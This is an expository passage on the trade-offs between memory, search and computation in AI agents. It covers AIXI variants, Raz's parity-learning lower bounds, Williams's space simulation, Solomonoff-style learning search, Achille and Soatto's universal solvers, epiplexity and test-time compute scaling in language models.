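More recent agents reduce planning by storing more. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own actions as well as the environment. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that it will follow its usual policy afterwards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that this agent does not always converge to AIXI's behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal if it occasionally acts at random and its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

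Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no model of the environment. They built a version with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the four-by-four grid. In rock-paper-scissors, AIQI computes 27 probabilities per decision, one for each combination of three actions and nine levels of reward. MC-AIXI-CTW runs 200 simulations of four cycles each, so it generates about 800 percepts per decision.

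AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three tasks. But to keep the runs short, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per decision on the grid, compared with 500 in the 2011 experiments. MC-AIXI-CTW also ran for only 10,000 cycles, compared with 100,000 for AIQI. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can reach optimal scores with far more computation. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AIQI needs less computation per decision, but not that it learns more from the same experience.

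Stored values are also harder to reuse than a stored model. Kim and Lee describe a task in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 at every step of an episode, and nothing if it starts with action 1 but later deviates. Any other first action gives a small, certain reward. If AIQI learns from the records of an agent that often starts with action 1 but rarely keeps to it, AIQI will assign a low value to starting with action 1 and avoid it. Given the same records, AIXI can use its model of the environment to predict that keeping to action 1 yields the larger reward, but it has to plan to do this.

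## Parity learning: a task where too little memory provably costs exponential time

MC-AIXI-CTW stores what it has learned as counts in a growing tree. For most tasks, nobody can rule out that a cleverer learner could manage with far less memory. But for one simple task, parity learning, there is a proof that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many examples.

### The task and two ways to solve it

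The learner has to find a hidden string of n random bits. It receives a stream of examples, each consisting of a random set of positions in the string and the parity of the bits at those positions. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones and 0 otherwise. The learner can't look at an example again unless it has stored it.

Suppose that n = 3 and the hidden string is 101. The first three examples might be:

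- positions 1 and 2, with parity 1;
- positions 2 and 3, with parity 1;
- positions 1, 2 and 3, with parity 0.

The first and third sets differ only in position 3, and their parities differ, so the third bit is 1. The second example then shows that the second bit is 0, and the first example shows that the first bit is 1.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations by combining them, does the same for any n. It needs only about n examples because, until the last few, nearly every random example adds new information. For n = 1,000, the learner stores 1,000 equations of 1,001 bits each, or about 125 kilobytes, and solves them in roughly n³ = 10⁹ steps.

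A learner with little memory can instead keep a single candidate string and test it on new examples, moving to the next candidate as soon as the current one fails a test. A wrong candidate fails half of all tests, so it lasts for two examples on average. The learner needs only n bits for the candidate and a small counter for the tests the candidate has passed, but it may have to go through all 2^n candidates.

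Other methods fall between these two. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, notes that Gaussian elimination can keep its equations in a form where part of each one follows a fixed pattern and needs no storage, which reduces the memory to about n²/4 bits. A learner with exponentially many examples can save more memory by using only those whose sets avoid a chosen quarter of the positions, which leaves a smaller problem.

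| Method, for n = 1,000 | Memory | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 1,001,000 bits | about 1,000 |
| Gaussian elimination in compact form | about 250,000 bits | about 1,000 |
| The same, avoiding 250 positions | about 141,000 bits | about 10^78 |
| Testing candidates one by one | about 1,000 bits | about 10^301 |

### Raz's theorem

Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured in 2015 that no method could learn parities with both little memory and few examples. Raz proved this, though with smaller constants than they proposed. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. With fewer examples, its chance of finding the string is exponentially small.

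For n = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, enough to store 39 complete examples. The theorem doesn't specify the rate of exponential growth, so it doesn't give a definite number of examples needed for this n. It also leaves open most of the range between 40,000 bits and the 250,000 bits that are enough for Gaussian elimination.

The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP. It limits only the learner's memory and the number of examples, so it holds even if the learner can do unlimited computation between examples. It also applies to randomly chosen strings, so the difficulty isn't confined to rare cases.

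The proof treats the learner as a machine that moves from one memory state to another with each example. With 40,000 bits of memory, the machine has 2^40,000 possible states. For n = 1,000, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose first that each state stands for a list of equations about the hidden string. To find the string, the learner must at some point reach a state with 200 independent equations. Pick any such state as the target.
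2. A new example can bring the learner closer to the target only if its equation is a combination of equations that the learner already has and equations on the target's list. At most 2^400 of the 2^1,000 possible sets meet this condition, so the chance is at most 2^−600.
3. This has to happen 200 times, and it becomes less likely each time. Together, the chances multiply to about 2^−140,000.
4. A real learner might store something other than equations, such as running totals. Raz shows that the learner's knowledge in any state is still close to a mixture of such lists. He can therefore split each state into at most about 2^90,000 new ones, each standing for a single list.
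5. The 2^40,000 states become at most 2^130,000. Since the learner reaches each target with a chance of only about 2^−140,000, it is very unlikely to reach any of them.

The argument fails for an exponentially long stream because the learner gets too many opportunities. The exponents are also why Raz's more detailed version of the theorem covers any memory below n²/20. For n = 1,000, this limit is 50,000 bits, the difference between 140,000 and 90,000.

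### Other hidden objects, noise and repeated passes

*Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) extended the result to a large class of learning problems. Each problem can be written as a table with a row for each possible example, a column for each possible hidden object, and the correct yes-or-no answer in each cell. If every sufficiently large block of the table contains almost equal numbers of yeses and noes, the learner needs either a large memory or exponentially many examples. In the strongest cases, the memory needed is on the order of log(rows) × log(columns), which for parity is n × n. Nearly all random tables have this property, and so do the tables for several kinds of polynomials and error-correcting codes. The bound holds even for a learner that only needs to predict answers slightly better than chance.

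If the hidden string contains only k ones, the bound weakens, and a learner needs either memory of order n × k or a number of examples exponential in k. Earlier work had used these sparse parities to show that some more familiar objects are also hard to learn with memory proportional to n, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The proof works because a fairly small tree can represent a sparse parity, so it doesn't show that a typical decision tree is hard to learn.

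Noise raises the memory requirement. In *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021), Garg, Kothari and colleagues proved that if each parity is correct with probability ½ + ε, the learner needs memory of order n²/ε or exponentially many examples. If 60% of the parities are correct and n = 1,000, n²/ε is ten million bits. The paper describes a simple method that stores about n²/ε² bits of examples, a hundred million in this case, and checks every candidate string against them. It conjectures that any method using less memory than this needs exponentially many examples. Even with enough memory, the simple method takes about 2^n steps, and the best known algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial.

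Learners still face a tradeoff between memory and number of examples when they can see the same examples more than once. In 2019, Garg, Raz and Tal proved that a learner with two passes over the stream needs either memory of order n^1.5 or about 2^√n examples. In 2023, Xin Lyu, Avishay Tal and colleagues extended the full one-pass bound, with memory of order n², to any fixed number of passes.

### Saving space when the input stays available

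Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns the multitape Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes, one cell at a time. Any computation that takes t steps on such a machine can run in space of order √(t log t). The best earlier bound, from 1975, was of order t/log t. For t = 10^12, ignoring constants, the new bound is about six million cells and the old one 25 billion.

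The method cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Computing the tape contents after one block requires the results of a few earlier blocks, and each result is about b bits long. Those results depend on still earlier blocks, so the dependencies form a tree up to t/b levels deep. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps a result at each level, which takes b × t/b = t cells and so saves no memory.

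In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to use the same cells at every level. Their algorithm adds each result to whatever a cell already holds and subtracts it again later. A simple version of the idea works as follows. If two cells hold unrelated numbers u and v, the computer can calculate the product of x and y without clearing them, because

(u + x)(v + y) − (u + x)v − u(v + y) + uv = xy.

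A more general formula of this kind reduces the space to the order of b + (t/b) × log b. Williams got his bound by setting b to about √(t log t).

Saving space this way takes an enormous amount of time, because the computer has to recompute x and y whenever it adds or subtracts them, and these repetitions multiply from level to level. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation as 2^O(√(t log t)). If the constant in the exponent is 1, simulating a computation of a million steps would take more than 10^1,300 steps.

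In *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, Asadi and Cleve (2026) reduce the repetition by storing some intermediate results. Their method uses slightly more space than Cook and Mertz's and evaluates a tree in time polynomial in the size of its full description. But in Williams's trees the length of that description is exponential in b, so even a polynomial-time method would be far too slow. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time to 2^O(√t), but their method has to borrow a very large memory full of other data and restore it at the end. Williams leaves open whether a better trade-off between time and space is possible.

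He also couldn't extend his theorem to all random-access machines, which can jump to any memory cell in one step. The proof covers them only if they use their memory in a predictable order. Henzinger and colleagues report that a 2026 manuscript from OpenAI gives a weaker saving for random-access machines in general, with space of order t^(4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Williams's theorem doesn't contradict Raz's, because his measure of space leaves out the input, which the computer can reread at any time. Gaussian elimination on a thousand equations takes about 10^9 steps, so Williams's method would need only about 170,000 cells of working memory, ignoring constants, but the million bits of equations would have to stay readable throughout. A parity learner can't reread examples it has discarded, so it can't use them to recompute an earlier result, and new examples contain different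 sets. Even if it could reread them, Williams's method would take exponential time, and Raz's theorem already allows a learner to succeed with little memory if it has exponential time and examples.

### From parity to general intelligence

Garg and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why memory matters in human thinking. An agent in the real world usually sees each event only once, as a parity learner does. The memory required can also be large. If each observation contains a million bits, like a small photograph, Raz's memory threshold is five gigabytes.

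However, parity is unusual because partial knowledge is almost useless. Someone who knows 990 of the 1,000 hidden bits can predict the parity of only one set in 1,024, because they can only guess when a set includes an unknown position. Knowing half the common words of a language, by contrast, is often enough to follow a conversation. When partial knowledge improves predictions across many examples, the table of answers isn't evenly balanced in every large block, so the general theorem doesn't apply. The theorems therefore prove that some tasks require a large memory to learn quickly, but not that everyday tasks do.

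Small changes to the task remove the need for a large memory. If each example revealed the bit at one random position, the learner could write the bits down as they came. It would know all 1,000 after about 7,500 examples, using little more than 1,000 bits of memory. A learner that could choose its own sets would need only 1,000 questions, one for each position. Raz's learner can't choose its examples, but an agent can often run experiments of this kind.

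In his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen rejects a broader argument from complexity theory, which holds that because important problems are hard, a better agent will solve only slightly larger ones and gain little from doing so. He also disputes an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself instead.

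Branwen's main objection is that worst-case results usually concern exact answers to every instance of a problem. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in this sense, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Small advantages can also have large effects. He calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

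Many of these objections don't apply to Raz's theorem. The hidden string is random, so the theorem isn't limited to worst cases, and approximate predictions are as hard to learn as exact ones. A faster processor doesn't help, since the theorem sets a minimum number of examples. But two of Branwen's other replies, using more resources and changing the problem, do apply. The million bits that Gaussian elimination needs fit easily on a phone, and an agent that can choose its own questions doesn't need that much memory. So even this theorem does little to limit a well-equipped agent.

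Branwen's argument doesn't reduce the time universal search takes. Finding routes through cities became manageable because people studied that problem and wrote programs for it, whereas Levin search and AIXI-tl have to allow for every possible program. He accepts that complexity theory shows that neither people nor AI systems are omnipotent. But he argues that setting a useful limit on AI would require a much more detailed analysis of how data and computing power affect performance on many tasks, and how that performance affects the world. Raz's theorem provides the first part of that analysis for one task, parity learning.

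## A universal solver that learns from past tasks

Levin search starts from scratch on every problem, even if it has just solved a similar one. In the mid-1980s Ray Solomonoff, who had introduced the universal prior, proposed a system that would get faster with experience. His paper *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* describes a search guided by a probability distribution over possible solutions. The system updates this distribution after each problem it solves, so that useful programs get shorter codes.

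### Short codes for useful programs

Solomonoff starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should place the bets in decreasing order of p/d, where p is the chance of winning and d is the price. A problem solver spends time instead of money, so it should try candidate solutions in decreasing order of p/t, where p is the chance that a candidate works and t is the time it takes to generate and test it.

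Because t is usually unknown in advance, the solver works in rounds, doubling the limit on t/p each time, as Levin search does. Solomonoff puts the total time at less than 2t/p, but this leaves out the earlier rounds. With those included, the total can reach 4t/p, which is the bound for Levin search with p in place of 2^(−l).

If the distribution contains everything known about the problem, no other method can be faster by more than a small constant factor. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the distribution, and Solomonoff warned that a superficial reader might take the speed guarantee as a claim to have solved most of AI.

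One of his examples is learning arithmetic notation from cases such as "35, 41, +", with the answer 76. The system builds programs from seven symbols, three that read the three inputs and four that add, subtract, multiply or divide. At first all symbols are equally likely, so the program "first input, second input, add" has a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343, or a code length of 8.4 bits. From more examples, the system learns that successful programs nearly always begin by reading the first two inputs, and that the third input determines the operation. The right program's probability is then close to one, and its code length is close to zero bits.

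The system learns by compression. After solving a problem, it spends about the same amount of time looking for a single code that describes its old knowledge and the new solution in fewer bits than two separate codes would. For example, it can define a new symbol for a recurring sequence of operations. Schmidhuber's later system, OOPS, stores each solution unchanged. Solomonoff hoped that compression would find general laws, which would make further laws easier to find. He pointed out that Newton could derive his laws much more easily from Kepler's than from raw astronomical data.

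Solomonoff admitted that "very little has been programmed". The only program written for the system compressed text, and he expected a human operator to do the compression at first. In *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (Solomonoff, 1989), he turned to designing training problems that would lead the system from a small set of concepts to harder tasks.

### Proper time

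Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto took up Solomonoff's proposal in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025). They wanted a theory that also covers language models that reason step by step before answering. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Achille and Soatto call a complete run from question to answer a trajectory, h, which has T(h) steps and probability ν(h).

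A universal solver can work on any problem whose answers can be checked. On each problem, it is at most a constant factor slower than any other system that solves that problem. The constant can depend on the other system but not on the particular question. Levin search meets this definition, and so does a system that draws programs at random and divides its time well among them.

Random guessing makes time hard to define. Suppose a computer has to find a 30-bit string by brute force, which takes up to 2^30 steps. A second computer guesses the first ten bits and searches only the other 20. Its successful runs take 2^20 steps, but only one run in 1,024 is successful, so it saves no work overall. Achille and Soatto therefore define the proper time as

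τ = the smallest value of T(h)/ν(h) among all successful trajectories.

For the second computer, this is 2^20 × 1,024 = 2^30, the same as for the first. An ordinary deterministic computer can find the trajectory in about 2τ steps by always extending the partial run with the lowest ratio of length to probability. This count excludes the steps needed to obtain the probabilities.

Sampling one run after another until one succeeds can take far longer. Suppose a model has a small chance, ε/2^n, of entering a dead end of 2^n steps, for every n. Each dead end adds ε steps to the average length of a run. Since there are infinitely many, the average is infinite, even if nearly all runs finish quickly. An agent can avoid this by cutting off long runs. If 5% of runs succeed within 1,000 tokens, restarting after every 1,000 tokens takes 20,000 tokens on average.

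### Each relevant bit halves the search

A trajectory with probability ν(h) has a code length of ℓ = −log₂ ν(h) bits, so its proper time is

τ = 2^ℓ × T.

Training on data D changes the trajectory's probability and therefore its code length. If the code becomes ten bits shorter, the search becomes 2^10 = 1,024 times faster. For example, Levin search needs about 13 days to find the 40-bit program of 1,000 steps. Once the solver has learned ten relevant bits, the search takes 18 minutes. If the solver has learned all 40 bits, it only has to carry out the 1,000 steps.

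A prompt can also supply these bits. If 1,024 techniques are equally likely to solve a problem, naming the right one provides ten bits. But the bits help only if they are about the solution. Training that makes the right trajectory five bits less probable slows the search by a factor of 32.

To find out how much a solver could gain at best, Achille and Soatto use algorithmic mutual information,

I(h:D) = K(h) − K(h|D).

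K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution, and K(h|D) is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when it can read the data. The difference is the information, in bits, that the data provide about the solution. Their theorem "Information is Speed" states that the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up equals this difference. They acknowledge that it follows by simple algebra once they have defined proper time. An engineer can't use the theorem to work out how many bits a given set of data will provide.

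Learning can also reduce T. A solver that has learned a short name for the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of signal processing, will try it sooner but must still run hundreds of steps each time. Achille and Soatto suggest giving the solver a special tool or a dedicated part of the network that computes the transform in one step. They compare this to a processor with complex built-in instructions, which take up more space on the chip but save time. In their theory, even a universal solver therefore benefits from specialised components, which it can learn from frequent use.

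### Where the memory-time law comes from

How much a solver can learn depends on how often useful facts recur. Achille and Soatto illustrate this with the Santa Fe process, a model that generates an endless series of facts. Before the series begins, coin tosses fix the answers to infinitely many yes-or-no questions. Each fact gives a question's number and its answer. Question k appears with probability proportional to k^(−1/b), where b is between 0 and 1.

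The number b measures how long-tailed the distribution of facts is. For b = 0.8, question 1 comes up about 5,600 times as often as question 1,000. For b = 0.5, it comes up a million times as often, so a few facts make up most of the series.

A learner can't predict an answer the first time it appears but knows it from then on. A series of n entries contains about n^b different facts, leaving out a constant. If the training data have n entries and a solution has T, the data help with the facts that occur in both. Their number is

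n^b + T^b − (n + T)^b,

because the last term counts the shared facts only once. Each shared fact saves one bit. When the training data are much longer than the solution, this comes close to T^b − b × T/n^(1−b).

Storing all the facts in the data takes memory M = n^b, again without constants. Achille and Soatto rewrite the formula in terms of M, drop the factor b in the second term and obtain

log₂(speed-up) = T^b − T/M^(1/b − 1).

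The first term is the number of different facts in the solution, which is the most that learning could save. The second is the loss from facts the solver hasn't stored. The table gives the results for b = 0.8 and a solution of T = 10,000 steps, along with the number of shared facts before approximation.

| Memory M | Training entries n | Bits saved, by the law | Shared facts, without approximation |
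|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 5,600 | −193 | 320 |
| 10^4 | 10^5 | 585 | 793 |
| 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^7 | 1,269 | 1,332 |
| 10^8 | 10^10 | 1,485 | 1,505 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1,585 | 1,585 |

The law fails in the first row, where it implies that learning slows the search. The training data there are shorter than the solution, so the approximation no longer holds. Most of the error in the second row comes from the missing factor b.

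The number of bits saved rises slowly with memory. Ten thousand times as much memory reduces the shortfall from 1,000 bits to 100. But each bit saved halves the search time, so those 900 bits make the search about 10^271 times faster. With b = 0.5, the solver could save at most 100 bits, and a memory of 10,000 would save 99 of them. A large memory therefore helps more in a world with many rare facts than in one with a few common facts.

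Keeping the solver close to the maximum also requires far more training data. By Achille and Soatto's formula, the data must grow as T^(1/(1−b)), which is T^5 for b = 0.8. A solution of 10,000 tokens would then need about 10^20 training tokens. In a note, they instead use an exponent of 1.25 and get 100,000 tokens, but the table shows that a solver with that much data saves only about half the possible bits. They also say that a solver that learns as it goes needs a constant factor more memory, because it must store facts before it can tell which will come up again.

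Even with these enormous speed-ups, the remaining search may still be infeasible. In the Santa Fe process, a solver that has stored every answer still has to find which questions the solution uses, and in what order. For b = 0.8, each choice takes about 8.5 bits on average, so a 10,000-step solution leaves about 85,000 bits to find. In practice, the problem statement narrows these choices, but the law doesn't include this effect.

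### Solvers that have no need to learn

A solver with unlimited time can find every checkable answer by brute force, so learning cannot increase its reward if only correct answers are rewarded. A chess program with unlimited time could examine every possible continuation and would need no knowledge of openings or tactics. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime.

Suppose an untrained solver needs 2^60 steps for a task. To solve it in 2^20 steps, the solver has to learn 40 bits of relevant knowledge. With 2^40 steps it has to learn 20 bits, and with 2^60 it doesn't have to learn any. Achille and Soatto expect a model's relevant knowledge to increase at first as the model and its time limit grow together, because a larger model can store more. Once the model can solve every task in time, further growth reduces the knowledge it needs to keep doing so.

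Achille and Soatto illustrate this with a sketched curve and report no experiment. The argument shows that a solver could succeed without learning, but training might still produce knowledge that the solver doesn't strictly need. No real computer has enough time to enter the savant regime on hard tasks, but brute force can be feasible on small puzzles, where a higher score may reflect more computation instead of better methods. They recommend measuring success per unit of computation and subtracting a time penalty from the reward during training. They note that many reasoning models are already trained with a similar objective.

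### Weaknesses of the theory

The theory assumes a verifier that can recognise a correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers come close to this, but a doctor choosing a treatment has nothing comparable. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as success, which their theory doesn't cover.

The solver can also be extended to tasks where a known function scores each answer. It then has to decide when to stop looking for a better answer. Suppose that another attempt carries a penalty of 0.1 points and has a 20% chance of scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0. The attempt is worth making only if the best score so far is below 0.5, because above that level the expected improvement is less than the penalty. To apply this rule, the solver needs good forecasts of its own chances, which it also has to learn from experience.

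A more serious problem is that nobody can compute algorithmic mutual information, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Engineers can measure how much training shortened a particular model's code for a known solution, but they can't calculate the theoretical maximum.

Even if they could, the maximum might be far from achievable, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. In the RSA example, suppose that the data D contain a public key and the solution h consists of its two secret prime factors. A short but very slow program can factor the key, so K(h|D) is very small. For a 2,048-bit key, the data therefore contain more than 1,000 bits of information about the solution. According to the theory, these bits allow a speed-up of more than 2^1,000, but nobody knows how to extract them quickly on an ordinary computer.

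The memory-time law also depends on an assumption about the data. Hilberg's law holds that the information shared by two neighbouring passages of text grows as a power of their length. Achille and Soatto cite evidence for this in natural language, with b at about 0.8, and assume that a generalised version holds for solutions to problems. They present their result as a strong justification for the power laws observed in reasoning models, but it derives one power law from another, so it explains those observations only if solutions follow the generalised law. Training data and new tasks must also come from the same source, which Achille and Soatto concede is often untrue.

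### Does a simple world leave nothing to learn?

Achille and Soatto argue that learning helps most when the world is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity makes learning easier. Suppose a process q generates past and future tasks, each independently of the others. Past tasks can then help with a new one only by providing information about q. That information can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest program for q, so the speed-up is at most 2^K(q). If the universal prior generated the tasks, a solver that already used this prior would have essentially nothing to learn.

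The bound is correct for their idealised solver, but it allows much learning in simple worlds. A source that takes only 100 bits to describe permits a speed-up of 2^100, or about 10^30. A search of that many steps would take 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, and learning could in principle reduce it to a single step. Unlike in the Santa Fe process, the speed-up can't keep growing for ever, but a constant factor of 10^30 may be all an engineer needs.

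The bound may not apply to a solver with limited time, because stored results can save time even when they contain nothing new for a solver with unlimited time. For example, the full table for inverting a 30-bit function adds almost no Kolmogorov information to the function's program, but it makes the search unnecessary.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes the learner's limits into account. They consider every program that can predict the data within a fixed time, and choose the one that minimises

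length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this much time can use. The remaining bits look random to such a learner, even if a short but slow program could predict them. Since nobody can search all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They get a rough estimate by adding up how much worse the network's predictions were during training than at the end.

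In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify a rule. Given the starting state of a row of 64 cells, the models had to predict its state after 48 steps. With rule 15, they soon made perfect predictions and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. With rule 54, they kept improving as computation increased, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules have equally short descriptions, so the complexity of the source can't explain the difference.

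In another experiment, the models saw the starting row with a few bits missing and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of missing bits. This is consistent with a strategy of trying every combination of the missing bits and discarding those that don't match the cells seen so far. The program that generated the data contained no such search, so the models had to learn a more complex procedure than that program.

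AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a short learning algorithm. It ended up with megabytes of knowledge in its weights. In Kolmogorov's sense, this knowledge contains almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, apart from any random choices in training. But a player with limited time can't recompute it during a game.

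The proofs are weaker than these examples suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they acknowledge is a very modest amount of structure. They think there is likely no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, but they don't prove it. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the learned structure will help with a particular new task.

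*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to financial markets. A risk model that receives only the output of a market simulator has to learn how the simulated market behaves. A model that also receives the simulator's code may have little left to learn, but only if it has time to run the code. In Conway's Game of Life, someone who knows the rules but can't simulate thousands of steps can make better predictions by learning how the common moving patterns travel and collide.

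## Trained networks: more stored parameters or more computation per answer

A trained neural network does most of its searching before anyone asks it a question. It stores the result in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the data, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed and everyone who uses the network benefits from the same computation, which amortises it on a very large scale.

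A language model needs one pass through the network for each token it writes, and a pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. To spend more on a hard question, the model has to write more tokens, for example by setting out intermediate steps or making several attempts. For a network with N parameters, the usual approximations are:

- training on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations;
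- writing one token takes 2 × N operations.

Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, and generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^14, so training used as much computation as about four billion such answers.

At two bytes each, Chinchilla's parameters fill 140 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits. A search that tried every bit string of that length would need 2^(10^12) attempts. Training avoids this by improving all the parameters together, but it lacks Levin search's guarantee of eventually finding any short, fast solver.

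### Training against search in Hex

Engineers can improve a network's answers by using more computation in training or for each answer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move, and Jones varied this search from 1 to 512 positions.

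On the 9 × 9 board, using ten times as much computation for training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. This held until the search covered only a single position, where the network chooses a move without looking ahead. If the same rate holds for small changes, the total computation for training and play is lowest when all the games together use about 85% as much as the training. A network that will play only a few games should therefore train less and search more.

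Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that the two traded off at close to one for one. He suggested that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The training needed for perfect play still grew exponentially, rising sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On this trend, a 12 × 12 board would need 343 times as much training as a 9 × 9 one.

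### When longer thinking replaced a larger model

Hex has exact rules, so a program can look ahead reliably. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a similar trade-off exists in language models. It tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems in school mathematics. The model could use extra computation either to generate many solutions, while another model graded the steps and guided the search, or to revise its own answer repeatedly.

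The study measured difficulty by the model's own success rate over 2,048 attempts at each problem, and divided the problems into five levels. Revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method by difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best of many independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the computation. About 38% of correct answers became wrong in a later revision, so the system had to choose among all the versions. On easy problems, a stronger search sometimes found wrong solutions that the grader scored highly.

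Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, without extra computation. Both had the same total computation budget for training and answering. The larger model needs more computation for both, so the smaller one could use the difference on its answers. The amount of extra computation per answer depended on how heavily people would use the model.

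| Tokens written in use, per training token | Computation per answer for the smaller model, compared with answering once |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Extra thinking was generally better on the three easier levels, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when the model would be used little. The larger model was generally better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. On the fifth level, no method of extra thinking helped much.

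Repeated attempts help much less on harder problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 63 independent attempts include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, that falls to 0.6%. Training can raise the chance of success per attempt, which is also how learning saves search time in Achille and Soatto's theory. The comparison between the smaller and larger models leaves out the 2,048 attempts used to measure each problem's difficulty, so it somewhat favors the smaller model.

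### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Snell and colleagues had to train special versions of their model to revise and grade answers, because even the strongest models did both poorly. Newer models write long chains of reasoning without this help. Researchers have also begun to choose training and thinking time together.

Snell and colleagues had assumed that both models would train on the same amount of data. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount of data in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They fitted formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters to estimate which combination of size, training data and number of attempts would do best within a given budget. A model of 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the computation Chinchilla uses for one answer. With Chinchilla's training budget, it can also train on 14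 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20.

Both of Roberts and colleagues' formulas favoured much smaller models with much longer training than the usual rule. They trained such models and found that they did better for the same computation, even after further training on specific tasks. However, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so a user without a reliable way to check answers would gain less. All their models were also small, so the recommendation for models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

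A larger model might make up for using more computation per token by needing fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found little sign of this in five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were simple and adjustable in size, such as adding up to 500 numbers or checking whether brackets match. Success rates fell roughly exponentially towards a floor as the problems grew. The gap above that floor shrank by about 63% for every 26 extra numbers with the smallest model, and for every 364 with the largest.

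The largest model could therefore handle lists about 14 times as long as the smallest model could, but it had 47 times as many parameters. The two models' correct answers to problems of a given size were about the same length, so each of the largest model's answers took roughly 47 times as much computation. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may be more efficient. A one-line program can add 500 numbers without error, so giving a model a calculator would help far more here than making it larger.

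Fewer operations also don't always mean a shorter wait for the user. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with several shorter ones run at the same time, with the final answer chosen by vote. The long chain needed fewer tokens, but the parallel chains reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

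### Storing more without computing more

In an ordinary, or dense, network, every parameter is used to compute every token, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The unselected experts take up memory but no computing time, so the model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

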